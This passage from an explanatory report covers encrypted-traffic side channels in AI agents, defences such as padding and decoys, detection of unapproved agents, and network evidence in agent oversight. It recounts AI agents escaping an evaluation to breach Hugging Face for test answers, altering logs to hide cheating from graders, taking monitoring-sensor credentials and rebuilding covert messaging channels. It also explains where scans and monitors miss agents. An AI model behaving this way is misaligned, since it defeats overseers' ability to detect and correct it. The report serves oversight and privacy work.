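The next round of changes followed Whisper Leak, which McDonald and Bar Or began reporting to providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for the models it hosts on its Azure cloud service. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already grouped tokens, though McDonald and Bar Or think they probably did so to reduce network events or screen updates, not to prevent leaks.

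According to Particle News' *Microsoft details Whisper Leak that reveals AI chat topics*, a summary from late 2025, Microsoft's researchers said that Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Google and DeepSeek had not rolled out fixes. This seems to conflict with the NetEcho study, which found that Anthropic's and Google's chatbots grouped and padded their tokens. The two accounts probably concern different services, since Whisper Leak tested APIs, which agents usually use to call models, and the NetEcho finding was about the companies' own chatbots. Both accounts are about a year old, so they don't establish whether Anthropic's and Google's APIs pad their replies in late 2026.

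OpenAI's padding is on by default, but developers can turn it off. OpenAI's documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* describes the overhead as small and suggests turning padding off to save bandwidth if the developer trusts the network between the application and OpenAI. The developer makes this choice, even though the conversation may be someone else's.

### What remains when one feature is hidden

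Padding affects sizes and random delays affect timing, but an observer may not need both. Pouryousef and colleagues tested this by removing one group of measurements at a time and retraining their classifier to identify which of ten models had written a reply:

| Group of measurements | Accuracy without this group | Accuracy with only this group |
|---|---|---|
| Packet sizes | 95.8% | 87.8% |
| Timing | 95.7% | 66.5% |
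| Bursts | 86.3% | 94.2% |

Accuracy was 95.7% with every measurement available, so removing packet sizes or timing made little difference. The size of a burst is the sum of its packets' sizes, and its duration is the sum of the gaps between them, so bursts preserve much of the information in packet sizes and timing. Even without bursts, the classifier was right 86.3% of the time.

However, deleting a column from a classifier's data changes less than a real defence would. Padding each packet also changes the size of every burst, so it could protect better than the first row suggests. If every packet had the same size, a burst's size would reveal only how many packets it contained.

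The type of prompt was easier to hide than the model. When the classifier had only the reply, its accuracy fell from 67.4% to 59.0% without packet sizes and to 60.1% without timing.

Changing single messages leaves other patterns in an agent's run intact. Pouryousef and colleagues could still identify a team's task more than half the time after removing every measurement of size, because the order and rhythm of the work remained. Zhang and colleagues consider batching and padding largely effective against reconstructing dialogue from packet sizes, but their system, AgentPrint, still recognised agents running inside ChatGPT, which used both. Padding the model's replies to the woman asking about lithium would make them harder to reconstruct, but her internet provider would still see the connection to the drug-information site.

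### Defences that work until the classifier is retrained

Some defences change what the model writes or how an agent behaves. Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions around each prompt without changing what it asked for, and the classifier's accuracy at identifying the model fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. They also changed the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Accuracy was 75.0% at a temperature of 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.0% at 1.5, so moving further from the original setting did not always lower accuracy more.

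These classifiers were trained on traffic with fixed prompts and settings. An observer who knew about the change could retrain them on new examples, and tests on browsing agents suggest that this would undo much of the protection. Lugoloobi and colleagues, for instance, used a classifier to identify the models behind such agents. Random delays made it less accurate, but retraining restored most of its accuracy.

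They also told agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure, so that different models would behave more alike. On one set of shopping tasks, this lowered the classifier's macro F1 from 0.917 to 0.443. Retraining the classifier raised it to 0.955, higher than before the defence, perhaps because the procedure made each model's behaviour more consistent. A classifier trained on visits with and without the procedure scored 0.889 without it and 0.910 with it, so an observer would not need to know whether the defence was on.

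Retraining the classifier also takes little data and computing time. It came close to its best performance with less than a third of the training visits, and fitting it took seconds once the data had been collected. Random delays, by contrast, slow down every task the agent does.

### Decoy questions

Decoys can help hide the list of sites a research agent visits, which padding does not conceal. Jeong and colleagues tested a defence in which a language model writes extra questions on related subjects and the agent researches them alongside the real one. If the user asks about Swahili food, for instance, the agent might also research a question about Italian cuisine. The user receives only the answer to the real question.

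The researchers report an average reduction of 29% in the attack's effectiveness. That figure matches the average fall across their six similarity measures with five decoys. The same calculation for their other tests gives the following reductions:

| Decoys per question | Real sites keep their order | All sites shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 9% |
| 3 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |

The first decoy provided most of the benefit. The attack did better with shuffling, even though shuffling should have made the real question harder to pick out. The reason is unclear, and some of the difference may be chance because there were so few test questions.

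The measures behind the average also differed widely. With five decoys, the rating for whether the observer guessed the same task fell by 58%, from 0.415 to 0.175, while the score for guessing the right kind of source fell by only 20%. Decoys on related subjects can disguise the details of a question, but an observer who sees only food sites will still conclude that the user is interested in food.

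The decoys did less to protect the user's personal traits. The researchers chose decoys to suit an invented person whose traits conflicted with the user's. The median accuracy of guesses about work fell by 24%, about demographic traits by 8% and about psychological traits by 4%, while guesses about behaviour were as accurate as before. To choose a conflicting person, the software has to keep a running estimate of the user's traits, which is a sensitive record.

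With five decoys, the agent does six research tasks to deliver one answer. Jeong and colleagues measured only part of the overhead, but model fees and downloads would probably rise to several times their usual level.

Visiting fewer sites would reduce both what an observer can learn and the overhead. When Jeong and colleagues cut the number of sites to a tenth of the usual, the observer's guesses about the question's purpose became as poor as with one decoy. A language model rated the quality of the agent's reports at 8.54, compared with 8.55 for the full set. The rating fell to 7.65 only when 2% of the sites were left.

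Which sites an agent visits matters as well as how many. Jeong and colleagues suggest relying on the model's own knowledge or on large general sites such as Wikipedia where possible. An agent that answered the lithium question from a general encyclopedia would reveal less than one that visited the website of a bipolar disorder charity. For questions that need a specialised source, they regard VPNs and anonymity networks as the only robust protection.

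### Downloading every link

A website can learn what an agent is looking for from the links the agent chooses. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* proposes hiding that choice by downloading everything a page links to, whatever the user has asked. The agent then reads and selects from the copies on its own machine. If it later needs other pages, it requests them together with randomly chosen ones, in random order.

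The first download reveals nothing about which link the agent wanted, because it would be the same for any task. Later requests still depend partly on the task, so some information can escape. Tests with 12 combinations of agent and language model gave these results for an attack by a hostile site:

| What the site tried to recover | Measure | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in a question | Precision | 0.87 | 0.29 |
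| | Recall | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| | F1 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Facts about the user | Precision | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| | Recall | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| | F1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

Recall barely changed for questions and rose for facts about the user. The site still recovered nearly all the true information, but more than two-thirds of what it inferred was now false. This protects a user well if the observer needs to be sure, but less well if suspicion alone could harm the user, because a sensitive illness would still be on the list with several wrong guesses.

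The defence raised the average number of page downloads per question from 6.5 to 27.9 in one collection and from 5.9 to 26.4 in the other. The model used 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tokens and took about 1.3 times as long, adding about a minute per question. Websites would also have to serve more than four times as many pages to each agent, and many already try to limit automated visits.

### What hiding costs an agent

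Microsoft recommends turning off streaming to chatbot users who are worried about privacy, though they then have to wait for the whole answer before reading any of it. An agent would lose little speed by doing the same, since it usually can't act on part of an instruction anyway.

Protections often have to be added by someone other than the people they benefit. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that few services besides those of large vendors padded their replies, because most developers who build on someone else's model can't make the changes to the streaming format that padding requires. Their users depend on the model provider to add padding and on the developer not to undo it.

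An agent might also alter its own traffic, and patterns that protect its user could then hide its conduct from the people who oversee it.

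## Network evidence in the oversight of AI agents

A firewall records an agent's connections whether or not the agent reports them. Suppose an agent that backs up customer records reports success, and its log lists only the company's server. If the firewall shows a large upload to an unfamiliar address, the report is incomplete. The company may have changed its backup provider, but someone should investigate.

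Records that an agent can reach are less dependable. In its technical report on a July 2026 security incident, OpenAI describes models that sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. But agents also obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so even security records stay independent only while agents can't reach the systems that keep them.

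### Finding agents that nobody has approved

A company can't oversee an agent it doesn't know about. *Detecting Shadow AI*, published in November 2026, cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. The paper argues that a company trying to find unapproved agents on its Windows computers gets better evidence from the computers themselves than from traffic analysis.

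It sorts the software into nine classes. Five are finished products: command-line coding agents, desktop agents, code editors built around AI, assistants inside ordinary editors, and browsers with built-in agents. The other four are programs that run models locally, frameworks for building agents, home-made scripts, and supporting software such as servers that give agents tools.

The study also lists six places to look for evidence: the program's name and publisher, the processes it starts, its connections, its installation records, its settings, and traces of past use. Claude Code left evidence in all six on the researchers' workstation. A short home-made Python agent left evidence in only two, its connections and its processes, because it connected to a model and ran a command shell, the program that carries out typed commands. It left no installation record, so a list of installed software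 would not have included it.

Looking for that combination of a connection and a shell seems an obvious solution, but plenty of ordinary software has both. The study makes the point formally by describing a running program p as

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

where β is its behaviour, including the processes it starts and the number, timing and volume of its connections, and ι is its identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector f that uses only behaviour must then give f(a) = f(b). If a is an agent and b is a script that fetches software updates in the same rhythm, the detector either misses the agent or falsely flags the script.

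This is true of an agent and a script with identical traffic, but real agents and scripts usually differ somewhat in timing and volume. A better detector might use the pattern of a streamed reply, or the gap between the end of a reply and the next command, but the study leaves that test to future work. It therefore doesn't show that traffic classifiers fail, though it raises practical objections to them. A company would have to capture traffic somewhere on the path and train classifiers for each agent and provider. Laptops spend much of their time outside the company's network, and an agent with a local model sends no model calls over a network. Even a correct classifier gives only a probability and doesn't identify the program or the person using it, while a computer's operating system can usually show which program holds which connection.

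Agent Detector is an open-source program that scans a Windows computer every hour. It has a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for model services. One of its rules checks for a program that is connected to a model and has started a shell. It doesn't read prompts, conversations or the contents of files.

They tested it on 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs, three of which were behavioural twins of the agents. For comparison, they tried two rules that ignored identity. One flagged any program with an encrypted connection and a shell, and the other did so only for programs that run scripts. Each test ran five times, and the table counts what happened in most of the runs:

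| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection and shell, script-running programs only | 9 | 4 |
| Connection and shell, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both simple rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. On the researchers' workstation, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and the program that runs the Windows desktop.

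Agent Detector's perfect score of 12 out of 12 overstates how well it would do in practice, as the study says. It found two of the agents in only three out of five runs. The researchers had also corrected the program after it failed on five of these same tests. With so few agents, the score is compatible with a true recall as low as 74%.

Scans can also miss an agent because of when they run. Many model services share delivery servers with other sites, so Agent Detector identifies them from the names the computer has recently looked up, and the computer keeps each name for only one to five minutes. When the researchers kept connections to four such services open, no scan could identify them after 295 seconds. In another test, they scanned 40 times at random moments while an agent worked on and off, and 15 of the scans detected it. An hourly scan can therefore miss an agent that somebody uses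 every day.

Even a successful scan shows only that an agent is present. The study argues that presence is what a company most needs to know about, because agents mostly do what their users ask, and whether a tool is allowed depends on what it is and on company policy. To tell whether an approved agent is misbehaving, an overseer needs evidence of what it does, and several incidents since 2025 show how such evidence has been found.

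### Alerts that looked like an ordinary fault

A team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba describes one such incident in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper about training an agent model called ROME. A firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team at first treated them as an ordinary security fault, such as a misconfigured network or a break-in from outside.

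The alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team compared the alert times with the training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs of those episodes showed that the agent had started the activity itself, although its tasks hadn't required it.

Matching times can be strong evidence. If an agent runs code during a fraction p of the day, the chance that k unrelated alerts would all fall in those periods is

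pᵏ

If some agent is running code 10% of the time, three independent alerts would all coincide with that activity by chance once in 1,000 cases. Alerts are not always independent, though, and a burst of 50 from one cause should count roughly as one. Timing alone is also uninformative on a large cluster where some agent is always running code, because almost any alert would coincide with agent activity. An investigator there has to match the machine as well as the time.

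The ROME team needed both the firewall alerts and the training logs to trace the problem. The alerts were the first sign of trouble, but on their own they pointed to an intruder or a configuration error. The training logs contained the explanation, though nobody would have known which episodes to read without the alerts.

### Requests too fast for a person

Anthropic's report *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (November 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state misused Claude Code to target about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and concluded that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Part of the evidence was that, at the campaign's peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no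 human operator could have sustained.

A network observer could also use rapid requests to distinguish a machine from a person typing commands, but could infer little about purpose from them. Ordinary users of coding agents generate rapid requests too, as do conventional scanning programs that involve no language model.

Anthropic runs the model, so it could read the requests as well as count them, but their content was misleading too. The operators had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences. Claude's account of the results was also unreliable, since it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. A target's record of failed logins would have shown more reliably what the attackers had achieved.

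### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The longest published history of detection concerns agents that nobody had told to attack anyone outside a test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities with an evaluation called ExploitGym and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. Agents got out of the test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find the test's solutions. The companies' own documents give this sequence:

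| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they saw | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent exchanging messages with other agents, and forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July 5 alert still didn't know how significant this was |
| June 27 | OpenAI's security staff | A scan of the research network from inside | It came from an ExploitGym run, which did not have to stop |
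| July 5 | OpenAI's security staff | A server outage, then an unauthorised account on the server | Someone or something had taken control of the server, which they rebuilt |
| By July 16 | Hugging Face | Many related signals in its security data | Autonomous agents had broken in, but the model was unknown |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security staff | Unusual activity by internal accounts | It came from ExploitGym, with no known link to Hugging Face |
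| July 20 | Both companies | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | They were probably investigating the same incident |

By June 27, the security staff had traced the scan to the evaluation and knew that agents were using an internal software server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run could continue. OpenAI's technical report gives no reason for the advice. One plausible explanation is that ExploitGym exists to test hacking, so the staff took traffic that looked like hacking as a sign that the evaluation was working as intended. A traffic classifier has the same difficulty during an approved security test, when traffic that looks like hacking is expected.

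The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems on July 11, two weeks after that alert. The network evidence had arrived in time and pointed to the right evaluation, but the people who received it misjudged its importance. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its technical report mentions the June 27 alert in the body but not in the table of key events. The alert is also missing from the timeline in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day.

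The July 5 investigation was also incomplete. Staff found and repaired the damage to one server, and the repair removed the agents' messages. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had set up a new way to exchange messages.

Hugging Face found the break-in by combining signals. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security data to separate real warnings from everyday noise, and the correlation between several warnings exposed the intrusion. A simple form of Bayes' rule shows why this can work. If the signals are independent, then

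odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

where each L is how many times likelier a signal is during a break-in than at other times. Suppose that one hour in 10,000 contains a break-in, and that each signal is ten times likelier in such an hour. One signal raises the probability of a break-in to only 0.1%, and few companies would wake anyone up for that. Five signals together raise it to 91%. If a routine maintenance job tends to set off all five at once, however, they are worth hardly more than one.

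Hugging Face hasn't published figures like these, and its disclosure doesn't list the signals. Security data usually covers activity on machines as well as traffic between them, so network evidence can't be given all the credit.

Hugging Face then used analysis agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models' safeguards blocked the attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis established what the intruders had done and which credentials they had touched, but not which model they had used, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model without any.

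OpenAI's next alert came on July 19 at 12:03 UTC. Between then and 17:37, when staff began stopping the evaluation, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. The alert concerned activity inside OpenAI that, according to the technical report, had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Investigators found the break-in, which was the larger incident, only because they followed up this separate activity.

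The attribution did not depend on traffic patterns. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, in which it also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Each company held part of the evidence, and neither could have made the connection as quickly alone.

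OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported it the same day. In the announcement, OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally. That fairly describes the July 19 alert, but Hugging Face had detected the break-in on its own systems days earlier. Accounts also differ slightly on when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists the contact under July 16, while OpenAI's technical report puts it on July 17, when the company asked as a customer whether its own data was safe. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27.

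### What OpenAI changed in its monitoring

In its technical report, OpenAI promises more sensors on individual machines and more network monitoring, including detection of unusually large transfers and of attempts to get around network restrictions. The largest change is to the monitoring of the models' written reasoning. Before the incident, automated monitors read this reasoning in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, use tools in training or evaluation.

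OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is credible because some of the reasoning was very explicit. But OpenAI also says its investigation used hindsight to improve its monitor's detection of the kinds of behaviour involved, and recognising a known incident is easier than recognising a new kind of misconduct. The network tool had raised its alert two weeks before the breach, and a warning from the reasoning monitors would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

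OpenAI has therefore also changed how staff should respond to alerts. For the most severe ones, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default when nobody knows what is happening. The rule might not have changed the outcome on June 27, though, because staff thought they understood the activity.

### Traffic, logs and reasoning as evidence of intention

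Investigators of the OpenAI incident had access to far more than traffic data, so the incident is useful for comparing what different records reveal about an agent's aims.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted traffic | That a connection took place, when, how much data moved and often where it went | What the data was and why it moved | Innocent work can produce the same pattern |
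| Records from the computer | Which program and user account made the connection | What the program was trying to achieve | A scan can miss an agent between its active moments |
| Activity logs | The commands an agent ran and the results | Whether it had permission, and what purpose the commands served | An agent may be able to alter them |
| Written reasoning | Goals, doubts and beliefs that the model put into words | Anything the model did not write down | The text may be incomplete or give a false justification |

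To someone watching the network, the scan on June 27 could have been the work of an intruder, a harmless test, or an agent exceeding its instructions. Activity logs narrowed the possibilities. Hugging Face could reconstruct the commands and separate real damage from decoy activity, but its first disclosure gives no motive. An outsider could reasonably have guessed theft or espionage.

The agents' reasoning showed that they wanted the solutions to a test. It also showed why many of them were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the answer the test required. They had read a public description of ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. An investigator who saw only the logged commands might have inferred a second, more sinister aim from the continued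 attacks.

Reasoning also distinguished agents whose traffic would have looked much the same at first. Several read the same messages about the attack on Hugging Face. One noted that the activity was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal of finding a solution. Another called it "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Until the first agent acted, a network observer could have known at most that both had contacted the same server.

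Outside researchers have also examined this evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two members of that research organisation and a contractor for Redwood Research, appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report. Independent review helps overseers who would otherwise have to rely on a company's interpretation of its own models' reasoning.

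Written reasoning still doesn't show intention directly. OpenAI found that its models wrote very explicitly about their attempts to deceive graders, but it found those attempts largely by searching the reasoning. Deception that left no trace in the text would have been much harder to find that way, so the candid cases may be overrepresented. Written reasoning disguised cheating in experiments by Wang, Joshi and colleagues, and it gave no useful warning of deception in experiments by Yuan and colleagues.

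Network evidence is most useful here as a check on the other records. It can contradict an innocent-looking log or explanation, as with the backup agent's unexplained upload, but it can't supply the true explanation. Nor does a firewall log with nothing unusual in it show that the agent behaved well, because the agent may have done something harmful that never crossed the network.

### Users' privacy and the need for oversight

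Padding and batching protect people from eavesdroppers, but they also remove evidence that an overseer could have used. A company's security team that sees only encrypted traffic can observe much the same things as an eavesdropping internet provider, so a defence that obscures packet sizes hinders both.

The argument against defences that disguise traffic, such as padding replies, is that some overseers can see only the traffic. A network administrator, for example, may have no access to an employee's laptop or the model provider's logs. In the ANT tests, some classifiers found most of the harmful runs from traffic alone. An administrator using one of these classifiers would probably miss more harmful runs if every provider padded its replies.

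The incidents above suggest that the loss to oversight would be limited. The evidence consisted of forbidden connections, a scan, a high rate of requests, odd behaviour by accounts, and credentials that turned up in two places. Nobody caught these agents by classifying the sizes of encrypted packets in a model's replies, so padding the replies would have hidden almost none of this evidence. VPNs and other tools that conceal destinations could do more harm to oversight, but a company can decide what connections to allow on its own network. OpenAI, for instance, is now restricting its research systems to a short list of approved destinations. An internet provider has no comparable authority over what its customers' agents do at home, and the case for hiding traffic is much stronger there.

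Monitoring an agent can also harm its user by exposing private information. Suppose a company's firewall records every site its employees' agents visit, in order to catch leaks of company data. If the woman who takes lithium asked her question at work, the firewall would also record her agent's visit to a charity for people with bipolar disorder. *Detecting Shadow AI* objects to traffic analysis partly for this reason, since inferring topics comes close to reading content that a tool for managing software doesn't need to see.

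False alarms make the intrusion worse. To check an alarm, someone usually has to open the agent's log, which may contain the user's questions and files. If harmful runs were rare, most of the logs opened at the error rates measured on ANT would belong to innocent people.

However, the alternatives to traffic monitoring can expose more. An agent's reasoning about the lithium question would include the name of the drug and perhaps the illness, while a record of sizes and times would not. Logs of an attack are also sensitive. Hugging Face considered it an advantage of GLM-5.2 that the attackers' data and the credentials in it did not have to leave the company's own systems.

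Agent Detector collects little data at a time and never reads a prompt, but according to the study, its hourly findings add up to a timeline of when each person works with an agent. How long a company keeps these records and who may search them can matter as much as what each record contains.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already requires employers to have a legal basis for monitoring, collect no more data than the purpose requires, and inform employees. Consent is a poor basis because employees are rarely free to refuse. Monitoring that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights also requires a formal assessment beforehand, and *Detecting Shadow AI* advises companies to assume that putting a sensor on every laptop requires one. In France, a company with at least 50 employees must consult its works council before introducing tools that can monitor their activity.

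When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it notifies the user, shows them the company's policy, and records their acceptance. Microsoft's comparable tool runs silently, according to deployment guidance quoted in the study. The researchers argue that silent discovery gives the company a list but doesn't give employees the information they need to follow the rules. The notice is designed for well-meaning people who may not know a policy exists. The researchers acknowledge that software on a laptop can't defeat a determined user who controls the machine.

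Monitoring conflicts least with privacy inside an AI company's own test environment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on test problems, not answering customers' questions, so OpenAI could have monitored all their reasoning and connections with little effect on anyone's privacy. Monitoring an agent that handles someone's medical questions in the same way would expose that person every time, even though the agent would nearly always have done nothing wrong.
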